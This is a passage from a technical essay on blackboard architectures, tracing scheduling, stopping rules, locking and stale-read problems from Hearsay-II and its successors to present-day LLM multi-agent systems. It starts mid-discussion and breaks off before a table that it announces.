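STALE also introduces CUPMem, which tries to correct old entries as soon as new information arrives. A language model decides whether to keep each entry that might be affected, mark it as outdated, replace it with a new value or mark it as unresolved. CUPMem also checks related areas for indirect conflicts. After news of a move, for instance, it checks what it has stored about commuting. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent, with the largest gains on questions that took an old fact for granted.

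CUPMem finds the related areas with a fixed scheme of facts about a person, such as health, location and routine. A software project would need a different scheme, and the search could miss a dependency that the scheme's designers had not foreseen. The method is also expensive, at about 37 cents per history compared with 2 cents for LightMem. The model making the decisions can be wrong in either direction, so a mistaken judgement could hide a valid entry from every agent that later reads the board.

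With recorded links, the search takes less work and is more predictable, and a system can follow the links in either direction. MemTX (Chen and colleagues) starts from a withdrawn entry and works forward through everything derived from it, including summaries, copies and actions. This warns all later readers, but it requires a central service that tracks what each item was derived from. PlanFence works backward from a plan when an agent is about to act on it. It needs no central service and doesn't check plans that no agent acts on. Until that check, however, an outdated plan stays on the board, and an agent that reads it only as background gets no warning.

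Another approach, StateAuditor, looks for responses that still rely on an outdated premise even though the new information is available. It can catch dependencies that nobody recorded, but it has to judge from the text what the response relied on, which is hard to establish for a language model. A system could combine the two methods by recording the entries in each prompt and auditing only the conclusions whose recorded entries have changed. The auditor would then have less to read, and it could dismiss the many false alarms that come from recording a whole prompt.

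Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on persistent memory and concluded that researchers have studied how to update an entry but not how to carry the update through to whatever depends on it. They found that rollback, which restores an earlier state after a mistake, was the rarest operation on stored memory. If the team with the wrong time zone withdrew the two notes and rewrote the code, the database would still contain a week of incorrect times. To repair them, someone would need to know which rows the old code had written.

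## Who acts next, and when the work stops

A correction on the board creates new work. Once someone finds that the web service returns local time, one agent could rewrite the code, another could repair the database, and a third could look for other notes that are based on the same mistake. The system has to choose among these actions, and choose again after each one, because every result makes other actions possible. It also needs a rule for when to stop.

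In Hearsay-II, more than 200 actions were often waiting at once. Erman and Lesser point out that with enormous computing power, the system could have run all of them wherever they applied and picked the best interpretation at the end. There were too many combinations for that, so the scheduler had to leave most actions undone. Choosing which ones to run is the hard part of the design, because an action's value depends on whether the hypotheses it builds on are right, which is unknown until the system has the answer.

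### How Hearsay-II set priorities

The scheduler relied on two descriptions that a condition program supplied with each proposed action. The stimulus frame was the set of hypotheses that satisfied the condition, and the response frame outlined the action's likely changes to the board.

According to Erman and colleagues, the scheduler favoured actions that used credible hypotheses, were expected to make a large advance, and relied on dependable methods that needed little computation. It also considered the best hypotheses at each level in each stretch of the recording, their length, and how much processing the system had done since creating them. If a promising phrase did not soon become part of a longer one, the system could lower its confidence in that phrase and turn to others.

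In simplified form, the loop was:

```
put the first condition programs in the queue
repeat:
    for each program in the queue:
        calculate its priority from its description and the state of the board
    remove the program with the highest priority and run it

    if it was a condition program:
        for each set of hypotheses that satisfies the condition:
            add an action to the queue, with its stimulus and response frames

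    if it was an action:
        for each change it made to the board:
            update the record of the best hypotheses
            add every condition program that this kind of change triggers
until STOP ends the search
```

Priorities also determined how many alternatives the system explored. Rival hypotheses with similar ratings led to actions with similar priorities, so the system worked on them side by side. When one hypothesis was rated clearly higher, the system mostly pursued that one. The developers tested the system on 34 sentences with vocabularies and grammars of varying difficulty. With the tightest grammar, increasing the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words doubled the processing time and raised the number of misunderstood sentences from two to four. With looser grammars, processing took about three times as long as in the easiest case, and the system misunderstood seven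 sentences.

The scheduler could only rank the actions in its queue. If all of them were poor, a policy module had to bring in better ones. Policy modules were knowledge sources that controlled the search, and their conditions could refer to the queue as well as to the board. For example, one could run when no waiting action had a priority above a certain level. WORD-SEQ-CTL could then change its goal so that WORD-SEQ produced more starting sequences. Changing WORD-CTL's goal made MOW run again, which could release more words. The system could start with a narrow search and widen it only after the search had stalled.

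### What the priorities achieved

The developers measured the effect of ordering the actions by comparing the scheduler with a version that had no priorities. That version ran every condition program, then every action that resulted, and repeated the cycle. It got at least one word wrong in 48 percent of the test sentences, compared with 29 percent with priorities. Priorities also cut the processing time by more than half.

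The comparison of island-driven search, which had an error rate of 33 percent, with left-to-right search, which had 53 percent, instead tested where in the recording the search could begin. The 29 and 33 percent figures are not comparable because the experiments used different vocabularies, grammars and versions of the modules.

Priorities helped only where the ratings were good enough. They were ineffective and even harmful for segments, syllables and single words, so the developers switched to a fixed order for those. When MOW proposed a correct word, about 20 wrong words typically competed with it, and the correct one ranked between fourth and fifth on average, so a scheduler that followed the highest rating would often have followed a wrong word.

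In their retrospective, Lesser and Erman conclude that flexible control needs some reliable hypotheses to start from. It also needs a problem whose alternatives are either very numerous or take a lot of computation to evaluate, because otherwise the system might as well examine them all. LLM agents easily meet the condition about computation, since evaluating one alternative can take a whole model call. It is more doubtful that they have reliable hypotheses to start from, because a model's stated confidence can be a poor match for its accuracy.

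Flexible control also made the modules more complicated. A module that ran again whenever new information arrived had to determine whether its earlier decision still held and, if not, what else to change. In the January 1976 version, a module called SEARCH worked this way and needed between ten and a hundred executions to check one word, which its replacement, VERIFY, did in a single action.

The control machinery took little of the computing time. Because the system had to check whether each change should trigger a module, changing an entry took 12 times as long as reading one. But modules read 29 times as often as they made changes, so this monitoring accounted for only 4 percent of a run. Maintaining the queue and calculating priorities took another 5 to 7 percent. Lesser and Erman considered the time spent on monitoring insignificant for actions that involved more than a tenth of a second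 of computation.

### Goals and plans

Hearsay-II's scheduler compared individual actions and could not easily detect when several concerned the same interpretation. If a phrase contained two unchecked words, for example, the queue might hold two actions to check the words and two to extend the phrase, one at each end. To detect that all four affected the same phrase, the system would have had to follow the links between entries, then update its conclusions each time the board changed. Lesser and Erman identify this updating as the main overhead.

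A policy module also had no good way to request a particular result. To get more words in one stretch of the recording, it could alter a syllable there so that MOW would run again. But its programmer had to know what triggered MOW, even though the modules were supposed to be independent.

Lesser and Erman designed a general remedy, the goal node, but had not built it by 1977. A goal node would be an entry specifying what kind of hypothesis to look for and where. Any module that worked at that level could respond, and if it lacked the necessary input, it could post a subgoal, such as finding more syllables in the same place. The scheduler would choose if several modules could respond, and the rest of the work would continue if none could. The node could also record how much work the system had already done on the goal.

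Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka built a system along these lines and described it in *Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control* (1982). They added a board for goals, organised in the same way as the board for hypotheses. New hypotheses led to goals, and goals led to subgoals at lower levels. The scheduler could then rate an action by both the quality of its data and the importance of the goals it might satisfy. In a speech system, the scheduler could process weak syllables sooner when they were next to a strong phrase, because they might supply the next word.

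*A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (Hayes-Roth, 1985) introduced the design of BB1, which treats control as a problem with its own blackboard. Entries on the control board can set a strategy for the whole task, a temporary focus or a rule for comparing actions. Control modules write and revise these entries, and a simple scheduler picks the action that best fits the current ones. In a program that works out protein structures, for instance, one entry might give priority to placing the large, rigid pieces. Once those were in place, a control module could replace it with an entry that gives priority to the smaller pieces. Hayes-Roth later used PROTEAN, a program of this kind, to demonstrate that BB1 could combine planning, opportunistic changes of focus and reasoning backwards from a goal.

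Control actions in BB1 wait in the same queue as ordinary actions, so improving the strategy takes time away from solving the problem. However, developers can read the strategy on the board and see why the system chose an action, whereas a priority in Hearsay-II was only a number.

Carver and Lesser (1994) surveyed several such schemes in *The Evolution of Blackboard Control Architectures*. Between Hearsay-II and the systems of the late 1980s, designers added explicit goals to the calculation of priorities, and then plans that a program could revise as it worked.

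### Three ways to choose among LLM agents

Designers of LLM systems can have a model pick the agents, let agents volunteer, or fix the order in advance.

| | A model picks | Agents volunteer | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LbMAS | Google's data-discovery system | A LangGraph program |
| Who chooses | A language model, before each round | Each helper agent, after each request | The developer, before the work starts |
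| Basis for the choice | The board and a description of each agent | The request and what the helper has learned about its files | Rules attached to the graph's edges |
| Model calls for choosing | One per round | One per helper for each request | None, unless a rule calls a model |

#### A model that reads the board

In LbMAS, the selector is a language model that receives the question, the whole board and a short description of each agent's abilities, then chooses the agents for the next round. The agents run one after another, and each adds its message before the next one reads the board.

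This selector has less specific information than Hearsay-II's scheduler had. It chooses among agents, while the scheduler chose among particular actions, each with a response frame. The critic's description, for example, may cover its role of pointing out errors, but not whether it would find any on the current board.

Choosing which agents act next also takes a relatively large share of the work, because the selector has to read the board too. If every call reads about the same amount, the selector does a third of the reading in a round when it picks two agents, and a fifth when it picks four. In Hearsay-II, scheduling took only 5 to 7 percent of a run.

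The selector can still save tokens overall by keeping other agents from running. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide whether to act, token use rose on MATH, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions).

| Benchmark | Correct with selector | Correct without | Tokens with selector | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1,140 questions | 971 | 975 | 5.1 million | 18.8 million |
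| GPQA-Diamond, 198 questions | 107 | 106 | 3.0 million | 13.3 million |
| MATH, 500 questions | 363 | 364 | 4.7 million | 13.9 million |

On these tasks, the version without a selector had practically the same accuracy but used 2.9 to 4.5 times as many tokens. Han and Zhang did not compare the selector with a random choice of the same number of agents, so the lower token use may have come from running fewer agents rather than from choosing them well.

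#### Agents that volunteer

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for answering questions that require finding the right files in a large collection. A language model sorts the files into groups by name, and a file agent examines each group in advance to learn how the data is organised. A search agent looks for information on the web.

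A main agent then works on the question. At each step it can plan, reason, run code, post a request for help or finish with a program that computes the answer. A request has no named recipient. Each helper decides whether it can contribute and, if so, writes a reply that only the main agent can read, which keeps the helpers from influencing one another. In one example, the main agent described the likely column names and data formats, and three of eight helpers responded with file locations, code for loading the data and advice on preparing it. Together, their replies covered all the files the answer required.

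Such a request closely resembles Lesser and Erman's goal node, since it specifies a result but not who will produce it. However, no scheduler chooses among the helpers. Every helper that judges itself able to contribute does so, and the main agent decides which contributions to use.

Salemi and colleagues argue that a coordinator cannot assign work well without knowing accurately what each helper knows, which is hard to keep track of in a large collection. Choosing a helper is even harder when their knowledge overlaps. For comparison, they built a version with the same kinds of agents in which the main agent called helpers by name and gave them tasks. The table gives the average score over three benchmarks.

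| Model | Main agent assigns | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

One question involved patients' ages and a protein measure called the APP-Z score. The volunteer version found the two files with these values and computed the right answer, 60. In the assigned version, the main agent used a more general protein measure from a different file and got 74.

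Volunteering had a clear advantage in some of the larger collections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on astronomy questions, which drew on 1,556 files, rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent. But this trend is based on only a few subject areas, and better file selection does not explain all the gains. On legal and wildfire questions, the volunteer version was worse at identifying the right files, yet its answers scored slightly higher.

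On a sample of 50 questions, volunteering cost about 1.8 times as much as assignment but took roughly the same time, because the helpers worked in parallel. Each volunteering request reached every helper at once. Assigned calls ran one after another, so consulting several helpers there probably used up several of the main agent's ten permitted actions. Part of the gain may therefore come from consulting more helpers, regardless of who chose them. A version that sent each request to all the helpers and required every one to reply would separate this effect from that of letting helpers choose whether to reply.

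Letting agents decide for themselves whether to act improved the answers in Google's system but only added cost in LbMAS. A likely reason is that Google's file agents had examined files that the main agent had not seen, so they were better able to judge whether they could help. In LbMAS, every agent read the same board and had no tools or data of its own, so the selector had about as much information as the agents did.

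#### A fixed workflow

In a fixed workflow, the developer might specify that a planner runs first, then a solver, then a critic, and that the solver runs again if the critic objects. The program can react to the board only where the developer has written a branch, so it cannot call an agent at a point the developer did not foresee. But choosing the next agent takes little or no computation, and developers can test each path in advance.

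Some speech researchers made a similar choice in the 1970s. In HWIM, the control program called the modules directly and contained information about each one. Its developers first had people stand in for missing modules, then replaced them with programs as they learned what each module had to do. They expected the interactions between modules to be stable by the time the program was complete. The designers of the SRI speech system also preferred explicit control, because they saw "a large potential for mutual guidance" that indirect communication would waste. Hearsay-II's developers expected their modules and the interactions between them to keep changing, so they accepted the extra machinery that indirect communication required.

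Developers can also have a program find the workflow. Han and Zhang compared LbMAS with AFlow, which tries workflows on sample problems and keeps the best one. For MATH, the search used 14.6 million tokens. Running the finished workflow on the test questions took 2.1 million, less than half of what LbMAS used. At these rates, a team would have to answer roughly 3,000 similar questions before the search saved tokens overall. AFlow was also slightly less accurate, at 69.3 percent against 72.6 for LbMAS.

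The two systems also used different agents and prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection method. It does suggest that a fixed order is worth the initial effort when the same kind of problem comes up thousands of times. A team with less repetitive work could let a model choose the next agent at first, record which sequences succeed, and build the common ones into a workflow.

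### Stopping a search

In the Feigenbaum example, Hearsay-II stopped when no waiting action seemed worth running. That judgement relied on estimates, so further work might have found a better sentence.

The search also ended if the system reached its time or memory limit. The developers set these limits based on past performance on sentences of the same length with the same vocabulary and grammar. STOP then selected several highly rated phrases, preferring long ones that overlapped little, and SEMANT combined them into the most consistent interpretation it could find. A user might therefore get a useful response even if the system had not found a complete sentence.

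HWIM could use a stricter rule because the ratings had a known upper limit. The program first scanned the whole recording for words. A word it later predicted from the grammar could not get a higher rating than the best word the scan had found in the same place.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the best words in three successive stretches of sound are rated 90, 80 and 85, so no sentence can total more than 255. The program has found a complete sentence totaling 245, 10 below the maximum. A phrase that covers the first two stretches totals 158, 12 below their maximum of 170. No third word can reduce that gap, so the phrase can't beat the complete sentence and the program can drop it. Another phrase for the same stretches totals 165, only 5 below the maximum. It could still lead to a sentence totaling 250, so the program has to extend it before it can stop.

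HWIM used a version of this measure called shortfall density, which also accounted for phrase length. Ordering the work by this measure guaranteed that the first complete sentence would be the highest-rated one the program could construct. Erman and colleagues caution that such a guarantee may require too much extra searching to be worthwhile. It also applies only to the ratings, and the highest-rated sentence may not be what the speaker said.

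### Stopping a discussion

With LLM agents, nobody can calculate a comparable upper limit on how much another round might improve an answer, so designers rely on an agent's judgement, agreement among agents, or a fixed limit to decide when to stop.

In LbMAS, when the selector picks the decider agent, the decider assesses whether the board contains enough for a final answer and, if it does, ends the work. Otherwise the work stops after a set number of rounds. Han and Zhang tried four round limits. Each cell in the table gives the average number of rounds used, followed by the accuracy.

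| Maximum rounds | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00; 84.3% | 2.00; 52.0% | 2.00; 72.8% |
| 4 | 2.88; 85.2% | 3.29; 54.0% | 3.04; 72.6% |
| 6 | 3.06; 84.2% | 3.44; 53.0% | 3.34; 71.6% |
| 8 | 3.15; 84.2% | 3.46; 51.0% | 3.35; 74.8% |

Longer discussions did not consistently produce better answers. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was highest with a limit of four rounds and lowest with eight, a difference of six questions. On MATH, it was highest with eight and lowest with six. Differences of this size could easily be chance. Two rounds were almost as accurate as four on all three benchmarks.

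The averages also suggest that endless loops were uncommon. Raising the limit from six rounds to eight increased the average by 0.09 rounds on MMLU, 0.02 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.01 on MATH. Each question that continued past the sixth round added at least one round to the total, so no more than about 9, 2 and 1 percent of the questions, respectively, did so, unless the runs differed in other ways. However, these questions have short, definite answers. In open-ended work, such as improving a report, a critic can always find something else to change.

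Extra steps may be more useful when they bring in new information. As Salemi and colleagues raised the limit on the main agent in Google's system from two actions to ten, scores improved on KramaBench, one of the three benchmarks. The agent could use those actions to open files, run code or get replies from helpers. An extra round in LbMAS only gave agents another chance to read and respond to what was already on the board.

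Stopping when all agents agree can end the work too early. On MMLU, this rule would have accepted every wrong answer that all the LbMAS agents shared. It can also keep agents working for no benefit. On MATH, the agents' vote was usually right but seldom unanimous, so the rule would have kept them working on most questions until the round limit.

If agents influence one another, waiting longer may itself produce the agreement, as it did when seven agents settled on the wrong answer about spiders. A safer rule would also require evidence for the answer, such as a successful test or a source an agent has checked.

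Hearsay-II could stop when no promising action was left, but that rule works less well with LLM agents. A knowledge source in Hearsay-II added nothing to the queue unless its condition held. An LLM agent usually writes something when a program calls it, even if it only rephrases an earlier message, and the new message may prompt other agents to respond. Google's system reduces this risk by letting helpers decline. A program could also end the discussion after a round with no changed answers or new evidence, but it would need to recognise the same point in different words.

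A fixed limit on rounds is still necessary as a last resort. When LbMAS reaches its limit, the agents vote on the answer. The user cannot tell this result from an answer that the decider considered ready unless the system also reports why it stopped.

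## How Hearsay-II handled simultaneous reads and writes

Hearsay-II ran one action at a time, but its developers hoped to run many at once. They estimated that reliably understanding several speakers with a large vocabulary would take 10 to 100 million instructions per second, and they expected a network of 10 to 100 simple processors to provide that power economically. Carnegie-Mellon had such a computer, C.mmp, and the developers were adapting Hearsay-II to it.

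In *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, Fennell and Lesser (1975) worked out what the blackboard would need if several modules used it at the same time, and simulated the result. A journal version followed in 1977.

### The hazard

Suppose a module reads a word rated 80 and starts to build a phrase from it. While it is computing, another module lowers the word's rating to 30. The first module then writes a phrase whose rating is still based on the 80. Each module worked correctly, but the board now holds a phrase rated too highly. If both modules had been revising the same rating, the later write would have erased the earlier one.

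This can happen even on one processor, because a module's condition and its action run at different times. An entry that satisfied the condition may change while the action waits in the queue. With many processors, entries can also change while the action runs.

Because the modules are independent, a programmer cannot arrange for them to take turns, so the blackboard has to prevent conflicts between simultaneous reads and writes.

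### Locks

A lock on a single entry gives one module exclusive access to it. In the example, the first module would lock the word, build and write the phrase, and then release the word. The other module could not change the rating until then. A module that only needs to read can request a read-only lock. Several modules can hold read-only locks on the same entry at once, and any module that needs to write to it must wait until they have all finished.

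A region lock covers a rectangle of the board, such as the word level between 0.5 and 0.8 seconds into the recording. It locks every entry there and stops other modules from adding new ones. Locks on single entries cannot prevent additions, because a module cannot lock an entry that does not exist yet.

That protection helps modules avoid creating duplicates. Modules in Hearsay-II usually checked for a similar hypothesis before creating a new one. Without a region lock, two modules could check at the same moment, both find nothing and both add the same word.

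Locks can also cause deadlock, in which modules wait for each other indefinitely. This happens if one module locks FEIGENBAUM and then requests FELDMAN, while another has locked FELDMAN and requests FEIGENBAUM. Hearsay-II's "super lock" avoided deadlock by taking any group of entries and regions in a single request, always in the same fixed order. For example, both modules would have to lock FEIGENBAUM before FELDMAN, so whichever locked FEIGENBAUM first could go on to lock FELDMAN too.

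The super lock worked only if a module could specify in advance everything it needed. This was often difficult in Hearsay-II, because a module followed links from one entry to the next and could not predict where they would lead. A module could lock a region large enough to cover every possibility, but then other modules might wait for entries that the first module never used.

### Local contexts and tags

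The board held only current values, but a module sometimes needed information about what had changed. Hearsay-II therefore gave each condition program and each running action a local context, a private record of relevant changes. For each change, the context stored the entry, the field and the old value, while the new value was on the board.

A condition program's local context covered the time since it had last run. If five syllables appeared while the program was waiting to run, it could then find all five without searching the board or needing the other modules to wait.

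Tags let a module work without keeping others away from the entries it relied on. In the phrase example, the procedure is:

1. The module tags the word, which records on the board that it is relying on the word's current state.
2. It builds the phrase in its own memory. Other modules can still read and change the word.
3. If another module changes the word's rating, the system sends a warning to the first module.
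4. When the phrase is ready, the first module locks the tagged word so that nobody else can change it.
5. It checks for warnings. If there are none, it writes the phrase. Otherwise it can recalculate the phrase or abandon it.
6. It releases the lock.

The module still needs the lock, because the word could otherwise change between the check and the write. But it holds the lock only for that last step instead of for the whole computation. Before the module writes, an outdated assumption can't harm other modules, because a module can affect them only by writing to the board.

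A condition program could also place tags for the action it was requesting. The action then received a warning if its starting conditions changed while it was in the queue.

Databases use the same plan under the name optimistic concurrency control. A transaction reads and computes without locking the data. Before committing its changes, it checks whether anything it relied on has changed, and if so, it usually starts again. The method is "optimistic" because it saves time only if conflicts are rare. Hearsay-II sent the warning as soon as the change occurred, so a module could stop early, and each module's programmer decided how it should respond.

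Fennell and Lesser found that region locks took the least computation and were the easiest to program, but made other modules wait the most. Tags caused the least waiting but took the most computation and were the hardest to add to existing modules. For example, a module that searched through linked entries had to remove its tags from every path it abandoned.

### What locking cost

To measure these effects, Fennell and Lesser modified the real Hearsay-II program to simulate several processors on a single-processor computer. The program switched between processes wherever one could affect another, and kept the simulated processors' clocks synchronized.

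Fennell and Lesser used eight knowledge sources, six condition programs and one recorded utterance. The knowledge sources worked mostly upwards from the sound, because the modules that worked downwards were not yet stable enough. The developers of the knowledge sources had not designed them to be interrupted, so Fennell and Lesser had to add the protection afterwards. They used tags in the condition programs, which were simple and rarely wrote anything else to the board. They mostly used locks in the knowledge sources, with region locks wherever possible.

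They first timed the basic operations with and without locking.

| Operation | Without locks | With locks |
|---|---|---|
| Read one field of an entry | 0.31 ms | 2.03 ms |
| Change one field | 13.96 ms | 18.44 ms |
| Create an entry | 35.81 ms | 50.77 ms |
| Retrieve entries that match a description | 25.07 ms | 109.45 ms |
| Find entries next to a given one in time | 23.44 ms | 92.00 ms |

Locking made reads take more than six times as long because the system checked each time that the module had access to the entry. If the module held no locks, the system also locked the entry briefly for that read. Retrieval required many such reads. Locking slowed writes by a smaller proportion because the monitoring they triggered already took a long time.

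The run included about 25,000 field reads and only about 1,500 field changes, so slower reads added a lot of time. Dividing an operation's time by its share of the run gives a total of about 148 seconds without locks and 351 seconds with them. Part of the increase came from unfinished code, such as the super lock, which nobody had yet optimised and which took 57 ms even before it locked anything.

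Locks, local contexts and the handling of separate processes took about half of the running time. Fennell and Lesser concluded that the system would have to keep at least two processors fully occupied just to offset the overhead of running in parallel.

### How much faster the system ran

They simulated up to 16 processors with locking on and sound arriving gradually, as in live speech. They calculated speed-up from how busy the processors were, except in the last column, which compares the simulated time with that of one processor.

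| Processors | Simulated time | Processors busy | Speed-up from processor use | Speed-up in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,076 s | 99% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 634 s | 98% | 1.98 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 389 s | 95% | 3.84 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 350 s | 54% | 4.36 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 351 s | 26% | 4.20 | 3.1 |

The elapsed time fell less than the processor figures suggest, because the total work grew. A single processor was busy for 1,067 seconds, while eight were busy for about 1,520 seconds in total. Going from eight to 16 processors saved no time.

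At most about 6 percent of lock requests led to a wait, but with 16 processors each wait lasted about two seconds, roughly as long as a whole run of a knowledge source. A knowledge source typically began by locking every region it might need and released them only at the end, so any other knowledge source blocked by those locks had to wait for it to finish. An average run made 27 lock requests, which works out to about 2.7 seconds of waiting per run.

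In one snapshot, the module that proposed speech sounds had locked regions on three levels. Six other processes were waiting for entries in those regions, two of them for the same entry. Processing from left to right made such collisions more likely, because most of the work at any moment concerned the same part of the recording.

Scheduling could also leave processors idle. With an earlier scheduling rule, one process ran alone on an eight-processor system from 220 to 380 seconds into the run, and then 25 new processes appeared at once. A condition program had been waiting in the queue while changes accumulated, and when it ran, it requested an action for each place where its condition held. Fennell and Lesser reduced the problem by raising a condition program's priority as its changes accumulated. The figures in the table are from runs with this improvement.

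To find out how much parallel work the knowledge sources allowed, the researchers removed the locks, supplied the whole recording at once and simulated 32 processors. The eight knowledge sources then kept the equivalent of 11.84 processors fully busy, up from 4.16 in the 16-processor run with locks. This comparison exaggerates the effect of locking, because having the whole recording also let the knowledge sources work on different parts of it.

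A fairer comparison comes from two runs with a ninth knowledge source, which proposed words. Both had the whole recording from the start. The run with locks used 16 processors, kept the equivalent of 5.60 busy, and finished in 155 seconds. The run without locks used 32 processors, kept the equivalent of 14.72 busy, and finished in 13 seconds. Although the second run had twice as many processors, those in the first were busy only 35 percent of the time, so another 16 would probably have made little difference.

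### Why the answers did not get worse

In their retrospective, Lesser and Erman report that Hearsay-II was, surprisingly, as accurate without synchronisation as with it, even though removing the locks should have reintroduced the hazard.

They attribute this to the way changes triggered modules. Suppose again that a module rates a phrase using an outdated rating for one of its words. The change to the word will probably trigger the module again, and it can then recalculate the phrase's rating. If it doesn't, another module may still find that the phrase fits poorly with other evidence. Hearsay-II already needed this kind of correction because its modules often misjudged the sound, and the correction worked the same way whether an error came from bad timing or bad data.

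Lesser and Erman compare this with a method for solving partial differential equations on several processors. The program repeatedly recalculates the value at each grid point from the values at neighbouring points. It can use slightly old values instead of waiting for the latest ones and still approach the solution, although it may need more rounds.

The evidence for this is limited. Lesser and Erman give no accuracy figures, and the simulated version had no grammar module and worked only upwards from the sound. The explanation also holds only if the change triggers the right module and that module can still correct its result. Both conditions were plausible for a speech system that chose its answer at the end, but an LLM agent may be unable to undo an action it has taken outside the board based on an old value.

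### Safety from adding entries

In principle, every queued action needed code to check that its starting conditions still held. Lesser and Erman found very little need for such checks in practice. Modules seldom altered what other modules had built. They mostly added new hypotheses to existing structures or verified unchecked hypotheses.

The September 1976 version went furthest in this direction, with fixed ratings and no deletions. If CONCAT read a phrase rated 84 and then waited, the phrase still had that rating when CONCAT ran. Another module might have added a better phrase in the meantime, but CONCAT's result would still correctly extend the phrase it had read, and could then compete with the better one.

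Adding entries instead of changing them therefore prevents both parts of the original hazard, because the entries a module relied on stay as they were and no module can erase another's work. However, the board keeps growing and may contain many superseded entries, so something has to choose among them later.

It does not protect a decision that depends on something being absent. Two modules can still add the same word if each checks for it before the other writes. A module might also start a computationally intensive search because a stretch of the recording has no good word, just as another module adds one. At worst, the system has a duplicate or does unnecessary work, which is usually less serious than losing a result.

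The simulated modules had used so many locks because each was written as if any other module might change anything it read. This kept the modules completely independent, so developers could add or remove them without reviewing the locks. Lesser and Erman concluded that complete independence did not justify so much locking. They preferred to let programmers rely on some general knowledge of what other modules did at each level, such as that they added words but did not change them. Programmers still did not need to know which modules did this, and the system remained easy to reconfigure. But a new module that violated these expectations could cause errors in modules that had previously worked.

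### CAGE and Poligon

In the late 1980s, Nii, Aiello and Rice at Stanford built two parallel blackboard systems, CAGE and Poligon. CAGE, a parallel version of the AGE toolkit, was for computers whose processors share one memory. Poligon was for computers in which each processor has its own. The researchers ran both on simulated hardware and tested them with Elint, a program that used radar signals to track aircraft. *Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1991) includes their reports on the two systems.

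Nii and her colleagues hoped for a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. In earlier experiments at Carnegie-Mellon, running rules in parallel had typically made programs in OPS, a rule-based programming language, eight to ten times faster. They expected to multiply that gain by dividing a problem into many loosely connected parts and working on all of them at once.

CAGE let developers run whole knowledge sources in parallel, the rules within them, or the separate tests within a rule. But when a central scheduler decided which knowledge sources to run, the speed-up stayed below a factor of three, however many knowledge sources and processors the researchers used. Every change went through the scheduler's list of events, and if the scheduler waited for a group of knowledge sources to finish, the slowest one delayed the rest. By Amdahl's law, a program cannot run more than three times as fast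 if a third of its work has to happen in sequence.

CAGE could also start a knowledge source as soon as a relevant change occurred. This removed much of the bottleneck but gave up most of the control over the order of work, so the programmers had to protect the data in other ways:

- A knowledge source could lock an entry once, copy all the fields it needed and release it. All its rules then used values from the same moment.
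- A rule could use a "conditional action", which checked a field's current value immediately before changing it. This was for cases where two knowledge sources tried to change the same field at almost the same time, and the first change made the second one inappropriate.
- Elint's programmers added times to events and values, because a delayed result from an old radar report could arrive after a newer one.

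The conditional action applied the idea behind Hearsay-II's tags to a single field. Nii and her colleagues rejected locking the entry for the knowledge source's entire run because it would have seriously limited parallel work. The region locks in Fennell and Lesser's simulation had caused the same problem.

Poligon had no central scheduler. Its designers assigned each entry on the board to a processor with its own memory and attached the relevant rules to the entry. A change to a field immediately triggered the rules for that field, which sent messages to change other entries. Many entries could be active at once, but no component had an overview of the solution.

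As a result, Poligon could give different answers each time it ran on the same data, and might not reach an acceptable answer at all. The designers tried to build quality control into each entry. An entry worked with whatever data it had, even if some was missing or out of date, and passed on a result only if it was better than the previous one. Its fields could also run code that kept their values in order and consistent when many rules tried to change them.

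Poligon also risked duplicates, since several rules could try to create an entry for the same aircraft. To prevent this, it sent requests for new entries through a manager for each level, but the manager could become a bottleneck. Entries near the top of the board could also become bottlenecks, because almost every new radar report led to an update there. One remedy under study was to send expectations down to lower entries, so that they would pass up only unexpected results.

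A scheduler can also prevent conflicts. Fennell and Lesser had suggested running actions together only if they used separate parts of the board, which might make locks unnecessary. They warned that this could leave processors idle and that the scheduler might not know in advance which entries an action would need. *Effects of Parallelism on Blackboard System Scheduling* (1991) describes a related approach that its developers tested on a real multiprocessor made by Sequent. Several actions ran at once on a shared board, and the scheduler chose them using information about how the system's goals were related. This extra information increased processor use.

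## Stale reads and lost writes among LLM agents

In Fennell and Lesser's simulation, a knowledge source typically took about two seconds to run. An LLM agent may spend several seconds or minutes generating text between reading the board and writing to it, and other agents can write throughout that time. This makes stale reads more likely, where an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed, as well as lost updates, where one agent overwrites another's work without either noticing.

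Suppose other agents change each entry about once every ten minutes, at random times. If a module reads ten entries and writes two seconds later, the chance that at least one of them has changed in the meantime is about 3 percent. If it writes 40 seconds later, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−10 × 40/600), or about 49 percent.

Identifying which entries to protect is also hard. Hearsay-II's condition programs identified the hypotheses an action would start from. An LLM agent, however, decides what to open as it works, and it may rely on something it read twenty calls earlier that is still in its context window. The system therefore can't lock the right entries in advance, and may be unable to determine which ones to check afterwards.

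### The stale-generation anomaly

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) formally defines the stale read for LLM agents. An operation has three phases: the agent reads some entries, generates its output, and then writes all its results at once. Stale generation occurs when agent A reads an entry at time *r*, agent B writes a different value to that entry at time *b*, and A completes its own write at time *w* without having seen the change, where *r* < *b* < *w*.

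In Khan's example, one agent books flights for a trip. Suppose it reads the date, 14 June, at 0 seconds (the times are added here for illustration). At 10 seconds, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. At 40 seconds, the first agent submits a booking for 14 June. Each agent works correctly and no program reports an error, but the booking contradicts the date on the board.

The booking and the date are separate entries, so both values survive. If the first agent had written back the whole trip record, including the old date, it would also have erased the user's change, a lost update.

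With a Hearsay-II tag on the date, the system would have sent a warning at 10 seconds. A language model can't take in a new message halfway through a reply, so the program calling it would have to receive the warning and cancel the call. The table compares this with other protections, assuming that a full attempt always takes 40 seconds and the date changes only once.

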